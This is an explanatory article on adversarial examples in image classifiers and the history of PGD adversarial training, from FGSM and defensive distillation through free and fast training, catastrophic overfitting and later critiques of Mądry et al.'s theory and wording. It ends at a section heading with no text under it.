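# PGD adversarial training and the expectation that robust optimization would solve adversarial examples

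## Adversarial examples and the first defences

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the best-known cases, an imperceptible change to a photograph can make an accurate image classifier give it a wildly wrong label. Since 2013 researchers have looked for ways to train models that withstand such changes. The approach that lasted is PGD adversarial training, which trains a network on images altered by projected gradient descent (PGD), a strong multi-step attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues introduced it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), deriving it from the theory of robust optimization. After four years in which one defence after another had failed, they wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach".

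### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image, x, and returns one of k labels. A neural network computes a score for each label, called a logit, and then uses a function called softmax to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to one. It returns the label with the highest probability. The logits depend on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights and written θ.

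The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly a network with weights θ does on image x with true label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. Changing a pixel value slightly in the direction of its entry's sign (up if positive, down if negative) raises the loss.

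Nearly all the early work used three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images, 28 by 28 pixels, of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images, 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of objects, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet, by far the hardest of the three, contains over a million photographs in 1,000 categories.

### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give x + r that label. Neural networks are too irregular for an exact answer, so they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimization routine. The search succeeded on every image they tried, for every network they studied. On MNIST, random noise that made the digits hardly readable left accuracy at 51%,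 while adversarial changes about a sixteenth as strong reduced it to zero.

Changes computed for one network also caused errors in others. In one MNIST comparison, examples computed on a network with two hidden layers of 200 units caused 20.3% errors on a smaller network that made no errors on the unaltered images. Networks trained on a separate half of the data also misclassified some of the examples, which ruled out a quirk of one training run.

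Biggio, Corona and colleagues found the same weakness through research on computer security, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017, first presented in 2013). They mainly attacked a classifier that separates malicious PDF files from harmless ones by counting keywords. Their attack followed the gradient of the classifier's score in small steps and projected the point back whenever a step took it beyond a set distance from the original file. Adding five to ten keywords got a malicious file past a linear classifier almost every time. An attacker without access to the classifier did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files and attacking that.

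Neural networks looked much more robust in these tests because the attack stalled. Their score was almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the gradient there was close to zero. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known harmless ones, the attack made progress again. This was an early case of what researchers later called gradient masking, where an attack fails because it lacks a useful gradient, even though adversarial examples exist.

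### Stating what the attacker may do

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies exactly what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows. For images, the threat model usually caps the size of the change at a perturbation budget, written ε. The size depends on the norm used to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

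The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which some papers write as ε = 8. A digital image stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. With this budget, an attacker can change a red value of 120 to anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range, and can change all 3,072 numbers in the image at once. If every number moves by the full 8, the change has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74 and an ℓ1 norm of about 96, with pixel values scaled to 0–1. MNIST researchers allow far more, often ε = 0.3, because the digits are almost pure black and white and stay legible.

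Clean accuracy is accuracy on unmodified test images. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. It is an upper bound on true robustness, since a better attack may find adversarial examples that the first one missed.

A white-box attacker knows the model's weights and gradients. A transfer attack needs neither, because the attacker computes adversarial examples on one model and uses them on another. Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues (2018) report in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* that the share of examples that transfer ranges from a few per cent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data. Adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat a particular defence, accounted for most of the early defences' failures.

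### The fast gradient sign method

The L-BFGS search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, found a much faster attack by asking why adversarial examples exist. A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum w·x, so adding a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. Under an ℓ∞ constraint of ε, the perturbation that raises the score most moves every pixel value by the full ε, up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. The score then shifts by ε·m·n, where n is the number of pixel values and m is the average size of a weight. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 values, an ε of 8/255 and an average weight size of 0.1, the shift is about 9.6. The many tiny changes add up because they all push the score the same way, whereas random noise mostly cancels out.

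Neural networks, they argued, are close enough to linear for the same trick to work, with the input gradient in place of the weights. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x_adv = x + ε·sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The fast gradient sign method takes one gradient computation. On MNIST, with a maximum change per pixel of ε = 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%. On ImageNet, ε = 0.007, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, was enough to change a network's label for a photograph of a panda.

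A fast attack, FGSM, made adversarial training practical. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but they had to run an L-BFGS search for each one. Goodfellow and colleagues instead minimized the average of the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the weights changed. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86% or more. The adversarially trained network still had an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining wrong answers.

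### Why FGSM training failed against stronger attacks

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) applied the method to ImageNet. Their network, trained on FGSM examples, classified FGSM images at ε = 8/255 more accurately than clean images (88.7% versus 76.6%). They called this effect label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its perturbation, and the perturbation is so simple and regular that a network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect disappeared when they switched to a one-step attack that doesn't use the true label but pushes the image towards the label the network rates least likely.

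With the leak closed, one-step training still seemed to work very well until Kurakin and colleagues tried attacks that take several small steps. The table gives the accuracy they measured at ε = 8/255.

| Attack at test time | Ordinary network | Network trained on one-step examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely label | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely label | 1.8% | 3.0% |
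| Many small FGSM steps | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The defended network did slightly worse than the ordinary one against repeated FGSM steps. Training on multi-step examples took a lot of computation and brought no benefit, and "Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale" suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

Tramèr and colleagues explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Adversarial training is supposed to lower the loss on the worst image within the budget, but FGSM training lowers it only on the image that FGSM produces. A flexible network can do this by becoming robust, so that no nearby image has a high loss. It can also reshape its loss around the training images so that a single gradient step leads to a harmless image, while damaging images remain elsewhere within the budget. They found evidence that training had weakened the attack in this second way, since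 even undefended networks easily classified one-step examples computed on adversarially trained networks. Mądry and colleagues later added that for small budgets, the loss is often close enough to linear for FGSM to find nearly the same images as a multi-step attack. With large budgets, their FGSM-trained networks showed no robustness to PGD.

### Distillation and detection

Other defences did not use adversarial examples in training. The most prominent was defensive distillation, from *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015). It trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, which makes the output probabilities less extreme. A second network then learns, at the same temperature, from those probabilities instead of the ordinary labels. The second network is used with T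 set back to 1. The reported success rate of attacks fell from 95% to under 0.5% on one network, and the gradients that attackers rely on shrank by a factor of 10³⁰.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) showed that the distilled network learns logits about T times larger than normal, where T is the distillation temperature. When the network is then run at a temperature of 1, the softmax saturates and the gradients become too small to guide attacks. They modified an existing attack by dividing the logits by T before computing the gradient and making two other small changes. The modified attack produced a wrong label of their choice on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded 86% of the time on an undefended network, so distillation had not improved security. Weeks later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness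 of Neural Networks* (2016), they presented three new attacks that succeeded every time, with or without distillation. Distillation's proposers wrote in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that it "can now be evaded".

Several groups had meanwhile given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten such detectors from seven papers. One, by Grosse and colleagues, added an eleventh class for adversarial examples to the ten digit classes of MNIST. It caught 98.5% of attacks when the attacker did not know about it. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the defended network directly, they succeeded every time, and the average change to the image was only 10% larger than without the detector. Five of the ten detectors added no robustness against adaptive white-box attacks,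 three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

In most of these cases, the defenders had honestly reported their results against the attacks of the day, but they had no reason to think that the next attack would fail too. Mądry and colleagues described the problem as a lack of guarantees, since nobody could say which class of attacks a given defence ruled out.

### The min-max proposals of 2015

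A formulation that addressed this complaint already existed. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, proposed to choose the weights that minimize the loss under the worst allowed perturbation:

min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + rᵢ, yᵢ) )

If the inner maximum is small for an image, no perturbation within the budget does much harm, whatever the attack. But that maximum is hard to compute. Huang and colleagues approximated it by treating the network as linear around each image, which amounts to a single gradient step and, under the ℓ∞ norm, to FGSM. On MNIST, with an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, their network kept 96.3% accuracy under the strongest attack they tried, against 90.4% for Goodfellow's method and 50.1% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, their method raised accuracy under attack from 41.0% to 75.0%. This gain is harder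 to trust because the attack was probably weak. An ordinary network with batch normalization, a routine training aid, scored 73.8% on the same test without any adversarial training.

Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, independently reached the same objective by starting from robust optimization, which seeks solutions that hold up in the worst case within a set of uncertain data. They also took one ascent step on the input for each descent step on the weights, though they mentioned that projected gradient descent could handle the inner problem. Their best MNIST network correctly classified 80% of a fixed collection of 1,203 adversarial images, and their best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 65% of a fixed collection of 1,712. They had computed both collections on an undefended network, so these results measure only resistance to transferred attacks.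 They used FGSM for fresh attacks on the defended networks.

Mądry and colleagues cited one of the resulting accuracies, 70% at ε = 0.7, as a sign that FGSM was too weak a test. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into a uniform grey square, and no classifier can then tell which digit it showed.

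## How PGD adversarial training works

Mądry and colleagues kept the min-max objective of 2015 and replaced its single gradient step with a much more thorough search. They wrote the objective as

min over θ of ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E [ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The set S contains every perturbation δ that the threat model allows, for instance every change of at most ε per pixel value. E is the average over the images x and labels y that the classifier will classify, which training approximates with the average over the training set. Objectives of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

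The maximum inside the brackets is called the inner problem, in which an attacker holds the weights fixed and looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. The trainer works on the outer problem, the minimum outside the brackets, by looking for weights that keep even this worst-case loss low.

A small enough ρ would be a security guarantee. A network that misclassifies an image gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so its cross-entropy loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.69. If ρ were 0.069, at most one image in ten could have an adversarial example within S, whatever algorithm the attacker used. But this guarantee depends on the true maximum loss, which an attack may not find, so researchers who use an attack to measure ρ get only a lower bound.

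### The linear case

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Take two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and a score w·x + b whose sign gives the predicted class. The margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the prediction is right, and the loss ℓ falls as the margin grows. A perturbation δ changes the margin by y(w·δ), and with an ℓ∞ budget of ε the attacker does best to move every pixel value by the full ε, setting δᵢ = −ε·y·sign(wᵢ). The worst-case loss is therefore

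max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(y(w·(x + δ) + b)) = ℓ(y(w·x + b) − ε‖w‖₁)

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the average weight has size 0.02, then ‖w‖₁ is about 15.7, and a budget of ε = 0.3 cuts the margin by about 4.7. Under the usual logistic loss, a margin of 4 means that the classifier gives the right label a probability of 98%. After the attack the margin is −0.7 and the probability is 33%. (This ignores the rule that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, which makes the attacker's job a little harder.)

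The formula no longer contains a maximum, so min-max training becomes ordinary training with ε‖w‖₁ subtracted from the margin of every image. Each weight adds to the subtracted amount in proportion to its size, so training shrinks the weights of pixels that are only weakly useful for telling the classes apart.

*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) points out that FGSM, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived from this linear case, is optimal whenever the input gradient is constant throughout the allowed set. In a neural network, the gradient changes from point to point, and it can change direction more within a larger perturbation budget.

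### One training update

Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the projection just clips each pixel to within ε of its original value. The method increases the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate than "descent", but the name comes from treating it as descent on the negative loss. One update of the network's weights then goes as follows.

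1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within its budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, and move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign.
3. Clip every pixel value back to the allowed range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, with the weights unchanged.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights on the perturbed images, with their true labels, and take one ordinary training step.

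On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0 to 255 scale. Suppose a red value of 120 starts at a random 117, and its gradient stays positive. The first five steps raise the value to 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The sixth takes it to the limit of 128, where it stays for the seventh. If the gradient changes sign between steps, the value moves back down, which cannot happen in a one-step attack. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with ε = 0.3.

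The network trains only on the perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues had mixed clean and perturbed ones. Each perturbation is used for only one update, because changing the weights also changes the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each batch, since it would start from a new random point the next time the image came up.

### How well PGD solves the inner problem

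A neural network's loss, as a function of the pixel values, has many separate peaks. PGD climbs to one near its starting point, but in principle a far higher peak could lie elsewhere in the allowed set. The 2015 papers had used a linear approximation for this reason.

To find out how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of a few test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The final losses for a given image were tightly clustered, with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the PGD-trained ones. The loss also rose quickly and levelled off after a small number of steps.

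The runs had found different peaks. The distances between the end points were close to those between random points in the allowed set, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. So the allowed set contains many distinct peaks of almost the same height, and it hardly matters which one PGD finds. Mądry and colleagues compared this to the common belief that training works because the many local minima of the training loss are about equally good.

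They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher peaks, though they acknowledged that isolated higher ones might exist. The experiment supports the conjecture only indirectly, because all 100,000 runs used the same algorithm and the same loss. If PGD tends to miss a peak, more restarts would probably not reveal it.

### Why capacity matters

Solving the min-max problem well is of little use if even the best available weights leave the worst-case loss high. A robust classifier has to keep the whole box of half-width ε around each point on the right side of the boundary, which can require a much more complicated boundary than an ordinary classifier needs to separate the points themselves.

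Mądry and colleagues tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a convolutional network with two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. With ordinary training, even the small networks became accurate. With PGD training, the small networks gave every image the same label. This makes sense given the objective, because a network that ignores its input and gives each of the ten digits a probability of about 10% has a loss of about 2.3 on every image, and no attacker can raise it. A network that uses its input but cannot separate the perturbed versions of different digits may have a higher loss. As the networks grew, they learned to classify under PGD training, and the worst-case loss fell.

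Mądry and colleagues found less even gains from capacity on CIFAR-10. Making a PGD-trained network's layers ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack only from 43.7% to 45.8%.

The MNIST network is small enough that Mądry and colleagues could inspect what PGD training had produced. In the first layer, only three of 32 filters were active, and each had a single non-zero weight. Together with the units after it, each active filter sets every pixel below some threshold to zero and passes on the rest. Since the digits are almost pure black and white, a threshold above 0.3 removes any allowed change to the background. They then tried building these features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but under a simple PGD attack that network misclassified every test image.

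### Danskin's theorem

Step 5 of the update holds the perturbation fixed and differentiates the loss with respect to the weights. This needs justification because the goal is to minimize the maximum loss, and the perturbation that attains the maximum also depends on the weights.

Mądry and colleagues justified it with a theorem that John Danskin published in the 1960s. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ ∈ S. Suppose that S is closed and bounded, and that the gradient of L with respect to θ exists everywhere and is continuous. Then the slope of φ in any direction h is

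φ′(θ; h) = max over δ* of h·∇_θL(θ, x + δ*, y)

where δ* runs over all the perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation, the gradient of φ is just the gradient of L at that perturbation. The worst perturbation does shift when the weights move a little, but the shift has no first-order effect on the maximum loss, so the update can ignore it.

Neural networks don't meet the theorem's conditions. Most use ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and leave positive inputs unchanged, so the loss has kinks where its gradient jumps. PGD also finds only approximate, local maximizers. Mądry and colleagues argued that training will practically never land exactly on a kink, and that a local maximizer is the true maximizer over some smaller set around it, so the update at least makes progress against perturbations in that set. They relied mostly on experiments,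 in which the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also notes that the theorem does not strictly apply but that the training works anyway.

Kinks in the loss are a smaller difficulty than the need for an optimal perturbation. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) sets out a more general version of the theorem that covers losses with kinks but still requires at least one exactly optimal perturbation. A suboptimal perturbation can even produce a gradient of zero, which leaves training stuck.

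In *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) found a mistake in a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues. The corollary says that a small step against the gradient at any exact maximizer lowers the maximum loss, as long as that gradient isn't zero. This can be false when several perturbations tie for the maximum. Cevher, one of the co-authors, gives a counterexample in his seminar slides, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, with a single weight θ, a perturbation δ between −1 and 1, and a loss of θδ. The maximum loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximizer, including δ = 1, where the gradient with respect to θ is 1. Any step against this gradient makes θ negative and so increases |θ|. Mądry and colleagues had shown that the maximum loss rises along the gradient and concluded that it must fall in the opposite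 direction. That is true of a smooth function, but |θ| rises in both directions from zero.

In this example θ = 0 is already the best weight, but the problem can also arise before training has finished. Suppose two perturbations of an image tie for the highest loss, and their gradients with respect to two weights are (2, −1) and (−1, 2). A small step of size t against the first gradient lowers the first loss by 5t but raises the second by 4t, so the maximum goes up. A step of size t against the sum of the gradients, (1, 1), lowers both losses by t.

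In adversarial training, many distinct perturbations of an image normally have almost the same loss, as the restart experiments found. This makes the inner problem easier, but the simple form of Danskin's theorem assumes a single worst perturbation. Latorre and colleagues proposed Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), which computes several adversarial examples for each image. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes it as looking for the best weighted combination of their gradients. Latorre and colleagues report that DDi raised robustness on CIFAR-10 faster than PGD, but only early in training and on networks with smooth units and no batch normalization. PGD training still did better on the usual networks, with ReLU units and batch normalization, and they had no theory to explain why.

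PGD training therefore lacks the proof its inventors offered for it, but its experimental results still stand. The flaw does little damage, probably because each update averages the gradients of many images, with new random starts every time, so the attack finds different peaks over the course of training. The outer problem is still harder than in ordinary training. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* reports larger and more variable weight gradients, which slow down the standard optimizer.

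### Whether the attacker maximizes the right quantity

*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) raises another objection, which concerns the loss. An attacker wants the network to get the label wrong, but classification error has no useful gradient because each label is either right or wrong, so PGD maximizes the cross-entropy instead. The paper argues that this substitution is sound for the defender but not for the attacker. Cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is an upper bound on the error, so lowering it forces the error down, but raising it need not raise the error.

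With three classes, for example, one perturbation might give the true label a probability of 40% and the other two 30% each. The loss is 0.92 and the prediction is still right. Another perturbation might give the true label 45% and a wrong label 50%. The prediction is wrong, but the loss is only 0.80, so an attacker who maximizes the loss would choose the first perturbation and fail to cause a mistake. With ten classes, the loss can get close to 2.3 while the prediction is still right.

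Robey and colleagues propose that the attacker should maximize a margin. For each wrong label j, the attacker searches for the perturbation that maximizes the logit of j minus the logit of the true label, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference across all j. If the largest possible difference is positive, the perturbation produces an adversarial example; otherwise, the image has none within the budget. The defender then trains on the chosen perturbation with cross-entropy as before. The game is non-zero-sum because the attacker and defender now have different objectives. The guarantee still assumes that the attacker finds the true maximum, which gradient steps on a neural network cannot guarantee here or in PGD.

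They called the attack BETA and tested it on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. On a network trained with ten-step PGD, a 40-step PGD attack left 45.9% accuracy and a ten-step BETA attack left 43.6%. In this case, the mismatch between loss and error therefore made the network look about two points more robust than it was. Against nine of the most robust public models, BETA came within 0.2 points of AutoAttack, a stronger set of four attacks that has become the standard test.

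Training on BETA examples made less difference. Under APGD, a PGD variant that adjusts its own step size, the best checkpoint from ten-step BETA training scored 44.3%, within a tenth of a point of the best from ten-step PGD training. BETA training avoided robust overfitting, a decline in robustness late in training. Its final checkpoint scored 44.1%, compared with 42.6% for PGD. But stopping PGD training at the right moment gives nearly all of this benefit, and BETA requires a separate attack for each of the nine wrong labels. These findings matter mainly to people who test defences, because an attack that only maximizes cross-entropy can make a network look somewhat more robust than it is.

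### The computing cost and "free" training

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss, then a backward pass through the layers. Ordinary training does this once per update. PGD training with K steps does it K times for the attack and once for the weights, so each update takes about eight forward-backward passes with seven steps and about 41 with the 40 steps used for MNIST. The MNIST setting is practical only because the network is tiny.

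*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that seven-step training of the wide network on CIFAR-10 took about four days on one graphics processor (GPU). Two earlier groups had used 53 and 128 GPUs for ImageNet.

Shafahi and colleagues noticed that PGD training wastes computation, because a single backward pass can produce the gradients for both the weights and the pixels with almost no extra work. Their method, "free" adversarial training, uses both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation at the same time. Since each backward pass moves the perturbation only one step, they train on the same batch m times in a row, and divide the number of epochs by m to keep the total computation the same. The next batch starts from the final perturbation of the previous one.

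With m = 8 repeats, a CIFAR-10 network took 785 minutes to train, compared with 780 for ordinary training and 5,418 for seven-step PGD. Its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.8%, compared with 45.8% for the PGD-trained network, though its clean accuracy was about a percentage point lower. Fewer repeats gave weaker defences, and with m = 2, accuracy under attack was only 33.9%. Training a robust ImageNet classifier with the same method took two days on four GPUs. Researchers still use the method as a faster substitute for PGD training, for example in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

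### "Fast" training

In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to FGSM, which most researchers had dismissed as a way to train robust networks. They started the attack from a random point within the budget instead of from the image. They also made the step slightly larger than the budget (10/255 for ε = 8/255), then clipped the perturbation back to the budget. Each update needs two forward-backward passes.

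They also borrowed two general techniques from fast-training competitions: a learning rate that rises and then falls within a short run, and lower-precision arithmetic. The table gives the time they needed to reach 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The timings for the original recipes come from running the published code on the same hardware.

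| Method | Epochs | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD, original recipe | 205 | 4,966 |
| Free training, original recipe | 205 | 674 |
| Seven-step PGD with the speed techniques | 10 | 17.5 |
| Free training with the speed techniques | 80 | 17.4 |
| FGSM from a random start with the speed techniques | 15 | 6.3 |

Most of the speedup came from a better training recipe and a smaller network, which cut PGD's training time from more than three days to under 18 minutes. Replacing PGD with FGSM cut the time by a further factor of about three. In longer runs, PGD was still the stronger method, reaching 50.7% robust accuracy in 69 minutes, while FGSM reached 46.1% in 12 minutes.

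For small MNIST networks at ε = 0.1, Wong and colleagues checked robustness with an exact solver, which can establish whether an image has any adversarial example within that limit. The solver confirmed robustness on 96.8% of test images for the FGSM-trained network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Wong and colleagues concluded that training a robust network doesn't require a strong attack, though testing one does.

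### Catastrophic overfitting

However, when Wong and colleagues started FGSM from the image itself, or doubled the step size to 16/255, the trained networks had 0% accuracy under PGD attack, despite clean accuracy of 85% or more. The networks had become moderately robust during training, then lost all of that robustness within an epoch or two, which Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting. This probably explains the earlier results with FGSM training, including those of Mądry and colleagues, whose wide FGSM-trained network scored 95.1% on FGSM images and 0.0% under PGD.

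Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded the collapse in one CIFAR-10 run. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. To measure how much the input gradient changes within the budget, they computed the cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby. A value of 1 means that the loss is locally linear and FGSM is exact. The cosine dropped from 0.95 to 0.05 within the same epoch. Training had reshaped the loss so that a single gradient step no longer produced an effective attack, a shortcut that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017.

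The collapse can also happen in a very small network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. There, they traced it to one filter that had become an edge detector, which strongly amplifies small pixel noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the cosine from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find individual filters responsible for the collapse in deep networks.

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by exposing the network to more varied perturbations, including ones that change pixel values by less than the full ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by forcing PGD to change every pixel value by exactly +ε or −ε. PGD training worked just as well (50.6% robust accuracy, against 50.5%). They argued that the random start helps because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the linear approximation is more accurate over short distances. Plain FGSM with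 its step cut from 8/255 to 7/255 did about as well as FGSM with a random start when they stopped both before any collapse.

A random start only delays the collapse. On CIFAR-10, it raised the largest workable perturbation budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy fell to zero again at 10/255. The collapse also returns with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed it from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Free training and two-step PGD also collapsed, at somewhat larger budgets.

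One remedy for collapse during FGSM training is to monitor the network with a PGD attack. Wong and colleagues ran a five-step attack on a single training batch at the end of each epoch and stopped training when accuracy against it suddenly dropped. With this check, the run whose FGSM attack started from the unaltered image reached 38.9% robust accuracy, but its clean accuracy was only 71.1%. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins, which lets the network recover and FGSM training continue.

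Andriushchenko and Flammarion addressed the cause more directly with GradAlign, which adds a penalty to the training loss when the gradients at an image and at a random nearby point point in different directions. GradAlign prevented collapse even at 32/255, but it made training about three times slower than plain FGSM, which uses up much of the time saved. Later methods reuse perturbations from earlier epochs, learn where to start the attack, or drop the clipping step and use larger perturbations. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024) reviews these methods and finds that the cause of the collapse is still not adequately explained.

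## What researchers predicted between 2017 and 2019

When Mądry and colleagues made their predictions, nobody had yet found the flaw in their use of Danskin's theorem. But their confidence came mainly from experiments, especially those with two PGD-trained networks, a small one for MNIST and a wide one for CIFAR-10.

### The results behind the confidence

Mądry and colleagues attacked each network in several ways, always within the perturbation limit they had used in training. The table gives the share of test images that the networks still classified correctly.

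| Attack | MNIST (ε = 0.3) | CIFAR-10 (ε = 8/255) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD with as many steps as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| PGD with a loss from Carlini and Wagner | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| Strongest PGD attack | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Strongest transfer attack from a second PGD-trained copy | 95.7% | 64.2% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 random starts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. The same 20-step attack reduced the accuracy of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, equal in size to the adversarially trained one, from 95.2% to 3.5%. FGSM alone reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. Mądry and colleagues described their adversarially trained MNIST network as "very robust", but they called their CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

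The robustness gains from PGD training did not appear to come from gradient masking. As Goodfellow explained in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), a defence that masks its gradients stops white-box attacks but not adversarial examples made for other models. Transfer attacks did much less damage to PGD-trained networks than white-box attacks did, so the networks' gradients were evidently still useful to an attacker.

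The MNIST figures give one reason for caution, because accuracy fell from 93.2% under a single 40-step PGD run to 89.3% under 20 longer runs, a difference of about 390 images in a test set of 10,000. PGD reached almost the same loss from every starting point in the restart experiments, but near the decision boundary a small difference in loss can determine whether the network classifies an image correctly.

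Both networks also classified every training image correctly under PGD attack. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that the optimization problem was tractable. This result also means that the CIFAR-10 network's poor score on test images came from a failure to generalize.

### How the wording changed

Mądry and colleagues ended their June 2017 abstract by claiming that adversarially resistant deep learning models "might be within our reach after all". They later replaced this with a more cautious sentence, calling robustness against well-defined classes of adversaries "an important stepping stone towards fully resistant deep learning models".

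"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" also described its security guarantee in two ways. In a revised preprint, the guarantee "would protect against any adversary". In the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2018, it would protect against "a well-defined class of adversaries". Both phrases are defensible, since a low enough worst-case loss rules out every attack within the allowed set. But a reader could easily take "any adversary" to include attackers who make changes outside that set.

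In the 2017 version, Mądry and colleagues expected better results on CIFAR-10 from "training networks of larger capacity". In the published version, they instead expected progress from understanding how adversarial training works and finding techniques to complement it. They did not explain the change, but their wide network already fitted the training images about as well as a larger one could have. The published version also dropped a remark that deep networks could be "immunized" against adversarial examples.

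Both versions of "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" make their boldest claim in the introduction, which states that secure neural networks "are within reach". Their conclusions express only the hope that robust models "may be within current reach".

### Four claims that can be tested

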